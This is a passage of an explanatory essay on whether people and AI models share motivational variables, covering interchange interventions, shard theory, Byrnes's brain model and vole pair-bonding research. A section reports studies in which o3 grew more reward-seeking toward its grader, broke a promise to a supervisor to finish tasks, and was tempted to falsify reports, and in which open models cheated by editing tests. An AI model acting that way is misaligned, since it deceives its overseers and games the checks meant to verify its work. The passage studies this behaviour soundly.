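A network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both procedures always give the right total, so ordinary sums can't distinguish them. A researcher can instead run the network on $(1, 2, 3)$ while replacing the activity at one internal location with the activity recorded there for $(4, 5, 7)$. If the location holds the subtotal of the first two numbers, that subtotal becomes $4 + 5 = 9$, and the network should answer $9 + 3 = 12$. If it holds the subtotal of the last two, that subtotal becomes $5 + 7 = 12$, and the network should answer $1 + 12 = 13$. An answer of 6, the original total, would suggest that the location plays no part in the sum.

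The choice of source matters. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the source $(4, 5, 6)$, which gives 12 in either case. Even $(4, 5, 7)$ can't distinguish a network that adds the last two numbers from one that adds the first and third:

| Subtotal held at the location | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
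| Second and third | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| First and third | 10 + 2 = 12 | 11 + 2 = 13 | 12 + 2 = 14 |

This is why the definition requires a match for every pair of inputs. Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs, so researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the share of correct predictions, called interchange intervention accuracy.

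Real networks may match an algorithm only partly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same sum with GPT-2 small, an early language model, and treats the three possible subtotals as states the network might pass through at different layers. Geiger and colleagues tested two networks on a hard set of logic problems about pairs of sentences. One, built on the language model BERT, got 88% right, and its internal states partly followed the steps of a logical procedure for solving them. The other got 46% right and showed no such structure.

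### When the mapping does too much

A network may spread a subtotal across hundreds of neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that redescribes the network's activity in new coordinates. They replace the value of one new coordinate and convert the result back into neural activity. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to learn such maps automatically.

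A flexible enough map can supply the algorithm itself, just as a long enough codebook can turn a shopping list into a love letter if the codebook already contains the letter. Philosophers had noticed a similar problem decades earlier. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount that early theories required only some mapping from a system's physical states to the states of a computation. Critics responded with "triviality arguments", which convinced many philosophers that the theories needed stricter criteria.

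*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that causal tests, which were meant to be stricter, also become trivial if the map can be any reversible function. Under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that for each possible output, every layer has some internal state that would produce it. Roughly, each state then identifies the input that produced it, so a reversible function can rearrange the states to match the algorithm.

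Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their theorem, because the maps also fitted networks that could not do the task. In one test, a language model read about two friends, one of whom gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had a single variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. On a simpler task about whether pairs of items match, they exceeded 80% with small untrained networks.

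One proposal is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, on the hypothesis that networks store information as directions in the space of their activity. In the test with the two friends, linear maps fit almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained, which is encouraging. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Another proposal is to require the map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on names that were not used to learn the maps, accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard also connect the question of which maps to allow with generalization and prediction.

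Even a linear map can make a model appear to use a rule that it doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked in a small language model for a rule that no competent speaker of English follows, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". They found an apparent variable for this rule, and swapping its value changed the verb as the rule predicts. But their map had combined a direction that separates men from women with an unrelated direction that makes plural verbs more likely.

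Their result for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was more worrying because the proposed algorithm was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one and get 91. If a network has a variable for the carried one, replacing it with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer to 81. Using a linear map, they found a part of the model's activity where this swap worked well. But when they deleted that part, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this isn't conclusive, but it strongly suggests that the model was not using the supposed variable. It might still carry the one in some other form.

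The same mistake could easily occur in research on motivation. Suppose one direction in a model represents that a person in a story is upset, and another causes the model to offer help. A linear map could combine the two into what looks like concern for the person, even if the model never uses the person's distress to decide whether to help.

### Several explanations of one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute it as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could search it exhaustively.

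Researchers found 85 different circuits in one small network that could each do the whole job alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. When they trained many more small networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one such fit.

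These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but preferring the simplest did not narrow them to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out and to pass several kinds of test. One could also accept several explanations as long as each is useful for prediction and control. For motivation, this is reasonable only while the explanations agree about new situations, since those are the situations people worry about.

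Showing that two networks share an algorithm may be easier than identifying the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. They then test whether one network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, neither resemblance should be consistently stronger.

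To check the method, Sun and Toneva built networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They made 100 versions of each design, all at least 96% accurate. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, versions of the same design scored high, different sorting designs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting design averaged 0.01. The networks gave nearly the same answers, but the scores still differed according to how the networks reached them. This kind of comparison is harder to make with people, because nobody can make 100 variants of a person's brain.

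### Testing for motivational variables

The strong version of the computational-level reply needs evidence that the same variables drive choice in people and in AI systems. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists algorithmic-level questions about deception, such as how a model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how the two combine to produce its answer. Researchers could ask similar questions about expected reward or another person's welfare.

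Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment so far, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, choose between pairs of tasks, and scored the tasks using the method from *Utility Engineering*. They then found a direction in the model's activity, which they call the preference vector, that predicted the scores. Adding the vector to the model's activity on one task and subtracting it on the other raised the probability of choosing the first task to about 99%, and reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

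The vector also tracked changes in the model's preferences. When a prompt told the model that it adored cheese, tasks about cheese scored higher. When a prompt gave it an evil persona, harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones, the reverse of the usual order. This is good evidence that something like an evaluation of the options affects the model's choices. It is less clear what the evaluation is about, because the vector also separates true statements from false ones and so may represent a broader kind of approval than a preference between tasks. Gilg and colleagues did not test for expected reward or concern for others, and they did not compare the model with a brain.

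An interchange intervention could test for expected reward more directly. Suppose a model chooses between 4 points for certain and a 50% chance of 10 points. The gamble is worth 5 points on average, so the model takes it. Researchers then replace the state at some location with its state from a different gamble:

| What the location holds | Source: 10% chance of 20 | Source: 10% chance of 60 |
|---|---|---|
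| Expected reward | 2, so it takes the certain 4 | 6, so it gambles |
| Size of the prize | 50% of 20 is 10, so it gambles | 50% of 60 is 30, so it gambles |
| Probability of winning | 10% of 10 is 1, so it takes the certain 4 | 10% of 10 is 1, so it takes the certain 4 |

Only a location that holds expected reward would make the model refuse the gamble with the first source and accept it with the second. The researchers should also delete the state to see whether the model's ordinary choices get worse, and try kinds of gamble they did not use to find the location.

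Concern for another person is harder to isolate, because helping people usually also earns approval. When a hospital's AI assistant tells a patient's daughter that visiting hours have changed, it helps her and also does what the hospital wants. To find out which motivates the assistant, researchers need source cases in which her welfare and the hospital's wishes conflict. For example, the hospital might want to send her a bill on the day of her father's funeral, or might prefer not to mention a mistake that she would want to know about. If a location in the network holds her welfare, replacing its state with the one from the funeral case should make the assistant less likely to tell her about visiting hours, while the state from the mistake case should not. If the location holds the hospital's approval, the state from the mistake case should have this effect and the state from the funeral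 case should not.

Testing the human side would be much harder. Researchers can set a network's internal state to almost any value, but their tools for changing activity in a living human brain are far cruder. In animals, they can stimulate or silence chosen neurons, which is closer to what the test requires but still not the same as copying an exact state from one occasion to another. For now, a claim that people and language models share a motivational variable would probably have to rest on interventions on the model, animal experiments, and weaker evidence from people, such as their choices, response times and brain scans.

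## Do people and neural networks form values by the same process?

Experiments on a trained model can show which internal states affect its choices, but not how those states arose. Defenders of the strong version of the computational-level reply can also compare how people and networks learn. If both form values in the same way, what we know about people may help us predict what a network will value. "Values" here means the lasting parts of a person's or model's motivation, such as honesty or a fondness for company. AI safety researchers disagree sharply about whether the two processes match, even though the main opponents hold similar views of the brain.

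### Shard theory

In 2022, AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how simple rewards could give rise to human values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was working, gives the example of a person whose brain produces a reward signal when a friend smiles. The signal strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. With enough repetition, the person acquires something like a friendship shard, which influences decisions about friends but perhaps not unrelated ones.

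The theory makes three assumptions about the brain:

1. Most of its circuits learn from scratch. Genes set up the general layout and some reflexes, but not concepts or complex preferences.
2. It does self-supervised learning, which means that it constantly predicts what its senses will report and corrects itself when it is wrong.
3. It does reinforcement learning, using innate reward circuits that respond to simple things such as sugar on the tongue.

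Pope qualified these assumptions in a June 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. Genes directly control the heartbeat and probably make a hand flinch from pain, and infants' eyes tend to follow faces. He also thinks values depend partly on which brain regions are close together and on how noisy neurons are.

David Udell's *Shard Theory*, an overview from August 2022, describes how a value might begin. A baby happens to get a lollipop into his mouth, and the sugar activates a reward circuit. The circuit can't distinguish the brain activity that led to the sugar from other recent activity. Udell suggests that it might strengthen everything that was active in the last 30 seconds but not just before that. This would include the activity behind both reaching for a bright red disc, which helped, and irrelevant kicking.

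Even a rule this crude can work over time. Suppose an action gains a point whenever something pleasant follows it and loses a point whenever something unpleasant does. If the baby reaches for red things 20 times, with 16 pleasant results and 4 unpleasant ones, reaching for them ends up with 12 points. If he kicks 20 times and the results are evenly split, kicking ends up with zero points.

Pope compares reward to a chisel that shapes values, and denies that the resulting person or network must want reward. Udell's evidence is that most people avoid heroin even though they know it would strongly activate their reward circuits. They can foresee that a craving for heroin would crowd out the things they care about now. The example fits shard theory well but doesn't prove it, because even someone who sought only reward would have a reason to avoid the years of misery that addiction brings.

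Udell applies the same account to artificial networks but admits that it has gaps. Adults get better at recognizing their past mistakes, sometimes long afterwards, and it is hard to see how innate circuits that respond to sugar could contribute to this. He also thinks the whole theory will probably fail, though he considers its rivals poorly supported too.

### Pope's three similarities

Pope has a practical reason for wanting the two processes to match. He thinks nobody can list everything that matters about human values, so the best way to reproduce them is to reproduce the process that created them. An artist who copies a painting by hand will match the colours less exactly than a camera would, but may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork without being asked to.

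Pope thinks brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, and that a smaller amount of reinforcement learning then directs what they have learned. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked for evidence that did not already assume this resemblance. Pope began with studies of representations, in which researchers recorded activity in people's language areas and gave the same text to language models. Weighted sums of a trained model's activity predict the recordings much better than those of a model with random weights. In some studies, the predictions are as accurate as the noise in the recordings allows. Models that learn to predict several tokens ahead match the brain even better.

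These results are impressive, but they are correlational and concern how people and models represent text. Similar representations can accompany different motivations. For example, two train passengers may represent "the baby is crying" in much the same way, even though one wants to comfort the baby and the other wants to change carriages.

Pope also argues that noise gives brains and networks a similar preference for flat solutions, in which small changes to the connections do little harm. Engineers usually train networks on small random batches of examples, so each correction to the weights is partly random. Suppose that a network has found a solution, and that moving one weight by a distance $x$ raises its error by $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, where $k$ measures how steep the surroundings are. If noise moves the weight by a typical distance $\sigma$, the average increase in error is

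$$\tfrac{1}{2}k\sigma^2$$

Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ adds 0.5 to the loss at a steep solution with $k = 100$, but only 0.005 at a flat one with $k = 1$. The noise therefore tends to push the network out of steep solutions and leave it in flat ones.

Filan asked how anyone can tell noise in the brain from signals that nobody yet understands. Pope said he had always heard that the brain was noisy but did not know which observations this was based on. He added that very precise calculations take energy, so evolution probably tolerated some imprecision. This seems plausible, but flatness only describes how far a solution can vary without harm, so we can't infer from it what the solution is for. The CoinRun agents described earlier also learned through a noisy process, but whether they went for the coin or the wall depended largely on where the coin had been during training.

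Finally, Pope argues that data influence what a system learns more than architecture does. He draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks and similar systems generalize, and on an experiment with a network that learned whether points on a plane lay inside a circle. After training, small changes to the network's weights mostly made the circle larger or smaller, and rarely added a bump to the edge to fit a single point. The circular data had biased the network toward learning about circles, and Pope expects the brain to adapt to its data in a similar way.

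Filan objected that if data matter so much, people and networks should turn out differently, because they learn from different data. Pope partly agreed, but replied that different kinds of data share a surprising amount of structure. For example, language models can learn to classify images encoded as text, and people born blind have much the same morals as everyone else.

If Pope is right about data, physical construction matters less, which supports the computational-level reply. But the data that shape a child's values include hunger, warmth and being picked up when she cries, and none of these is in a language model's training. The two agents in the simulated house had the same learning rule but developed opposite preferences because their rewards differed. So the more the data matter, the less we can infer about values from a shared learning rule.

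### Heritable values and learning from scratch

Behaviour geneticists have found that many human values are partly heritable. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined twin studies of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 49%. Estimates for political values are around 40%, and religiosity is heritable too. Growing up in the same home often seems to have little effect on such traits. Critics conclude that shard theory leaves too little room for evolution.

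Heritability measures how much of the variation among people is associated with genetic differences, but not how the genes have their effect. Mathematical ability is heritable, for instance, although evolution can't have built algebra into the brain. Genes could instead affect how certain brain regions learn, or how strongly a person's reward circuits respond to something. Pope told Filan that he guesses about half of the variation in most behavioural traits is genetic. He suggested that people who find awe especially rewarding might be more likely to become religious.

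Filan wondered how genes could connect a reward to awe if each brain learns to represent awe in a different place. Pope answered that innate circuits could respond to a pattern of activity instead of a location. Anger tends to go with both hunger and pain, so a circuit that responded to what hunger and pain have in common would respond to anger more often than to most other states. He similarly attributed the rats' sudden interest in the salt lever to an innate signal that had become linked to what they had learned.

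These replies preserve the assumption that most circuits learn from scratch, but they make it harder to draw conclusions about AI. If a person's religious feeling depends on how strongly her brain rewards awe, we can't expect a network to develop the same feeling unless its training also rewards awe.

There is also evidence from neuroscience that innate rewards are more complex than shard theory suggests. Adam Marblestone points out in Asterisk that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different features of a fly's internal state. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, older regions that help control basic drives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company. If much of the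 brain's evolved complexity is in these regions, they may supply rewards much more specific than "sugar is good".

### Learned concepts and innate signals

These older regions are central to how Steve Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It does its own simple sensory processing. For example, its superior colliculus detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing a scene.

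The steering subsystem can't form complex concepts. Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, and some of that shame would come from the steering subsystem, even though it has no representation of scientists or professional admiration. Evolution could not have specified which neurons would represent those concepts in a particular adult.

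Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. They work roughly as follows:

1. The steering subsystem produces an innate reaction, such as laughter when a baby detects a little danger but is basically safe.
2. A Thought Assessor receives activity from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict the reaction.
3. Connections that improve the prediction grow stronger, and the others weaken.
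4. Later, a learned concept that predicts the reaction can help to set it off.

A simple error-correcting rule shows how this could happen. It is an illustration and not part of Byrnes's theory. Let $x_i$ be 1 if concept $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be the strength of its connection to the assessor. The assessor's prediction is $\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i x_i$. If $y$ is 1 when the baby laughs and 0 when she doesn't, each connection changes by

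$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,(y - \hat{y})\,x_i$$

On alternate evenings a father creeps up and tickles his daughter, and she laughs. On the other evenings he doesn't, and she stays quiet. The lamp is on every evening. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5, the connections develop like this:

| Evening | What happens | Father creeping up | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Tickling | 0.50 | 0.50 |
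| 2 | No tickling | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Tickling | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 4 | No tickling | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Tickling | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 6 | No tickling | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Eventually | | 1 | 0 |

The girl's brain now links her concept of her father creeping up with an innate reaction, although nothing in her genes refers to her father. As she grows up, the assessor can learn to respond to more abstract mixtures of danger and safety, such as a slightly rude joke. Byrnes thinks the brain may contain hundreds or thousands of such assessors.

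Marblestone considers Byrnes's theory promising but unproven. Byrnes has not worked out all the biology or the algorithms, and Marblestone thinks testing them properly may require large brain-mapping projects that would take years.

Pope cites Byrnes's work in support of shard theory, and the two agree that most of the brain learns from scratch, guided by innate signals. They draw different conclusions about AI partly because Byrnes puts more weight on what those signals are. Marblestone notes that people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains have a similar structure. A machine with a person's learning subsystem and a squirrel's steering subsystem might care mostly about acorns, even though its values would form by much the same process as a person's.

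### Why people and language models imitate

Byrnes's main argument against the comparison is that language models and people imitate differently. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a June 2025 essay, he argues that pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, turns observations directly into behaviour. When the training text contains "thank you", pretraining makes the model more likely to produce those words in a similar context. A toddler who hears the words learns to expect those sounds, but she doesn't learn from this expectation how to move her lips and tongue.

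A pretrained model can imitate without wanting to, but in Byrnes's view children imitate because they want to, and that desire ultimately comes from reward signals. That is why people are selective about whom they copy. A boy whose older cousin takes up skateboarding may want a skateboard if he admires the cousin, but may lose interest in skateboarding if he despises him.

Songbirds, which Marblestone discusses for another reason, show that an animal can learn to imitate through reward, though human imitation may work differently. A young bird memorizes an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note has come closer to the remembered one. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these signals fade and it performs the song as it has learned it so far.

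In Marr's terms, Byrnes's objection concerns the learning algorithm and the rewards that help define its problem, not the difference between cells and chips. He expects future AI to run the human brain's learning algorithms on computers, and he explicitly sets aside networks that copy neurons' electrical spikes and whole-brain emulation.

Byrnes also thinks that AI with a more brain-like learning process would be more dangerous than today's language models. It would have no human text to imitate, and sharing the brain's learning algorithm would not be enough to give it the innate social drives that make most people care about others. Engineers would have to find out how to write those drives into its reward function. Byrnes is working on this problem and says that nobody has solved it.

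One reply is that people don't separate expecting from wanting as cleanly as Byrnes suggests. A man who has always expected to take over his father's farm may never have asked himself whether he wants to. Such cases weaken the contrast, though they don't show that the man learned his expectations the way a language model learns text.

Byrnes's view still leaves some use for human psychology. He thinks language models gain human-like desires and habits through imitation, because these underlie the behaviour the models copy. If so, a model and a person could end up alike even though they learn by different processes. Knowing how people behave would then help us predict what the model does, though knowing how they acquired their motives might not.

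How long this remains true depends on how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that the share was about 99%. He illustrated this with partly invented chances that a model solves a hard mathematical problem:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ times |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 10 times |
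| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% | 30 times |

Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten by which training raises the model's success rate, or 95%. Counting in powers of ten is a sensible way to measure how far training has narrowed down the possible outputs. But someone who uses the model to write proofs would probably care more about the later stages, which raise its success rate from one in a thousand to three in ten.

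### Values that people learn from words

Byrnes treats learning from text as a difference between language models and people. Beren Millidge's *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) suggests that people, too, acquire many of their values through language. According to Millidge, human values are mainly verbal concepts in the cortex, linked by association and by how good or bad each concept feels. In this account, we learn them largely without rewards, by absorbing how other people talk, and simpler reward signals then help connect them to behaviour. Millidge warns that the account goes far beyond the science and is almost certainly wrong in many details.

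Ideas learned from other people explain some values better than rewards such as sugar and smiles do. A woman who has never been on strike may refuse to cross a picket line because her parents and their friends talked about solidarity at dinner. She can also apply the idea to an industry she has only just heard of. ErisApprentice (2024) similarly argues in *Shard Theory* that shard theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local within the brain.

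If Millidge is right, people and language models share an important source of values. A model is trained on far more text about solidarity than anyone hears in conversation, and may represent the concept just as well. But in people, the concept's connection to action depends partly on rewards such as approval and belonging, whereas pretraining connects words directly to outputs.

Byrnes would add that a person can understand a value without having it. He mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about other people and accidentally taught them to fake empathy more convincingly. The patients already knew the words for caring about others. This suggests that language can extend a concern for others to new cases but may not be able to create one.

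### Predictions about reinforcement learning

The three views suggest different things about what happens to a model's kindness when developers add more reinforcement learning. Some entries in this table extrapolate from what their proponents have written:

| View | Source of kindness in people | Source of kindness in language models | Effect of more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Simple rewards and experience | Training data and rewards | Strengthens whatever motives helped to earn reward, each in its own contexts |
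| Byrnes | Innate social drives | Imitation of human text | Erodes kindness, unless the rewards include something like social drives |
| Values through language | Mostly words, tied to action partly by rewards | Similar words, tied to action by prediction | Depends on whether kind concepts still guide action |

Some invented numbers illustrate Byrnes's reasoning. Suppose a pretrained model has 100 patterns of behaviour, of which 60 are reliably nice, 5 are nice only until betrayal is advantageous, and 35 are rude or incoherent. Training on human approval removes the 35. It can't separate the 60 from the 5, because both look nice to the people giving approval, so the reliably nice patterns still outnumber the treacherous ones by 12 to 1. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks then favours whatever succeeds. If lying and cheating sometimes help, the 5 might triple relative to the 60, and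 the ratio would fall to 4 to 1. Byrnes thinks better training environments could slow this decline, but he doesn't know whether they could stop it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested something close to this prediction. They studied four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They examined whether the model paid more attention to its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, as training went on.

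This is hard to measure because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the users want. Simply telling the model that they disagree is not reliable either, since it may recognize a test. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos:

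1. One copy of the model read that the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and that users preferred ordinary loops.
2. Another copy read the reverse.
3. Both copies wrote code for the same tasks.
4. The researchers compared how often each copy used comprehensions.

A model that follows the grader will use comprehensions more in the first copy, and a model that follows users will use them more in the second. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates, the measure is

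$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithms allow fair comparisons between choices the model makes often and those it makes rarely.

Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding-style choices and six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, with each pairing tested in both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions against each of the other three authorities. Gaps between those other authorities changed much less, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become better at learning from the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uneven on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

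They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version | Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
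| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the main change is the fall to 9% once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two open models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one choice of style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

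The o3 results support Byrnes's expectation that reinforcement learning can make good behaviour depend more on reward. They do not show that the model stopped caring about people, or that it had cared before. The method also can't distinguish wanting the grader's approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. The results come from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3, which suggests that it may depend on the details of training.

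Shard theorists could accept the findings too. On Udell's account, anything a network can represent that helps it earn reward may become a value, and "what the grader wants" fits that description. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that may appear in one context and not in another. Shard theorists and Byrnes disagree about how far reward-seeking will spread. It would help to know whether a model with much more of this training becomes callous in conversations that don't resemble a graded task.

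### Imitation, consequentialism and character

Byrnes extended his argument in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He argues that in practice an AI can achieve something impressive only by imitating skilled people or by what he calls consequentialism, which is searching for actions that will bring about an outcome it wants. He thinks imitation brings some human kindness with it, while consequentialism is ruthless unless someone designs it not to be. He expects ASI to need consequentialism, whether ASI grows out of language models or replaces them.

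People have built up language, science and industry over thousands of years without outside help. Byrnes thinks it fundamentally impossible for language models as we know them to do the same, even if millions of them were sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of that time.

An imagined optimist in the essay objects that individual people rarely get far beyond what they have learned from others, and that even leading experts usually go only one small step further, which language models can also do. Byrnes answers that people go much further collectively and over time. Language models now solve hard problems that people have already posed, but this does not settle his doubt, because founding new sciences for centuries without help is a different task. One reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, so conclusions about older models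 may not hold for long. If so, newer models may fit Byrnes's warning about consequentialism better than his doubts about imitation.

Several readers questioned whether imitation and consequentialism are the only options. One pointed out that people learn a lot just from being surprised, which seems to be neither. The same reader suggested that a language model might come to pursue goals the way people do, as an ambitious inventor can still refuse to build something dangerous. This reader thought it more than 50% likely that such systems can be kept nice through character training, which teaches a model to act as a certain kind of person would.

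Byrnes replied that a system that keeps learning without human input needs an objective standard to correct its errors, and that pursuing that standard will gradually weaken whatever kindness the system began with. The reader answered that people use the values they already have to interpret new experiences. People often notice when they have succeeded at a task by sacrificing something they care about more, and the reader argued that a model could learn to check itself in the same way.

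This would give a model's character roughly the role that social instincts have in people. The comparison is reasonable, but a person's innate drives stay largely fixed while she learns, whereas further training changes the same weights that a model's character depends on. The reader proposed continuing character training for as long as the model keeps learning.

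## Does value formation depend on physical detail?

Byrnes and the shard theorists disagree mainly about learning algorithms and rewards. The strong version of the computational-level reply also depends on the premise that physical construction affects motivation only through the algorithm. Drugs, gene editing and brain surgery provide some evidence about this premise in animals and people. In neural networks, researchers can study a related question by changing the random numbers that training starts from.

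### The screening-off test

A description screens off a detail when, once we know the description, the detail gives us no further information about the outcome. If a shopper knows that a cash register adds correctly, she learns nothing more about her bill from hearing that it uses gears, so this description screens off the gears. It doesn't screen them off if she wants to know whether the shop can stay open during a power cut.

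For values, the test is

$$P(\text{values} \mid \text{algorithm}, \text{detail}) = P(\text{values} \mid \text{algorithm})$$

Experience and rewards are the same on both sides of the equation, since we already know that they affect a learner's values. If the equation holds, someone who knows the learner's algorithm can ignore the physical detail when predicting its values.

A physical detail can have a large effect on values solely by changing the learning algorithm. For example, a drug might make a person learn faster, and faster learning might change what she wants. A counterexample to the view that physical details affect values only through the algorithm would be two learners with the same algorithm, experience and rewards whose values differ because of something physical. Such pairs are hard to find, partly because few experiments on animals or people measure the learning algorithm separately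 from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### Pair bonding in voles

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting bonds with a mate. According to *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding*, a bonded vole seeks out its partner, attacks strangers and becomes distressed when the pair separate, though it may also mate with others. To detect a bond, researchers let a vole choose between its partner and a stranger, typically for three hours, and record where it spends its time.

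Montane voles are closely related to prairie voles but don't form such bonds. The two species differ in where their brains have receptors for oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals between neurons. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* reports that prairie voles have more of these receptors in reward-related areas, such as the nucleus accumbens, while those of montane voles are concentrated in areas that control innate sexual behaviour.

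Early experiments suggested that something close to a chemical switch controls pair bonding in voles. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reviews studies in which researchers removed the ovaries of female prairie voles and infused oxytocin into their brains. The females came to prefer their partner to a stranger, but not if they also received a drug that blocks oxytocin. In males, blocking one type of receptor for vasopressin, a related hormone, could prevent both the preference for a partner and the aggression towards strangers. In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a virus to add this vasopressin receptor to the forebrains of male meadow voles, a promiscuous species. The males then huddled more with a familiar female than with a stranger.

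In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues got a very different result. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to produce prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* recounts that, to the researchers' surprise, both males and females still bonded, preferring their partner after living together for a week. The results may differ because a vole that develops without the receptor comes to rely on other signals, whereas a blocking drug acts on an adult brain that already depends on oxytocin.

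Lacking the receptor may still affect how quickly voles bond. In 2025 Annaliese Beery and colleagues studied friendships between voles of the same sex. Ordinary voles preferred a familiar companion after about a day together, but voles without the receptor took up to a week. If bonds between mates are similar, a test after a week of living together could miss the delay.

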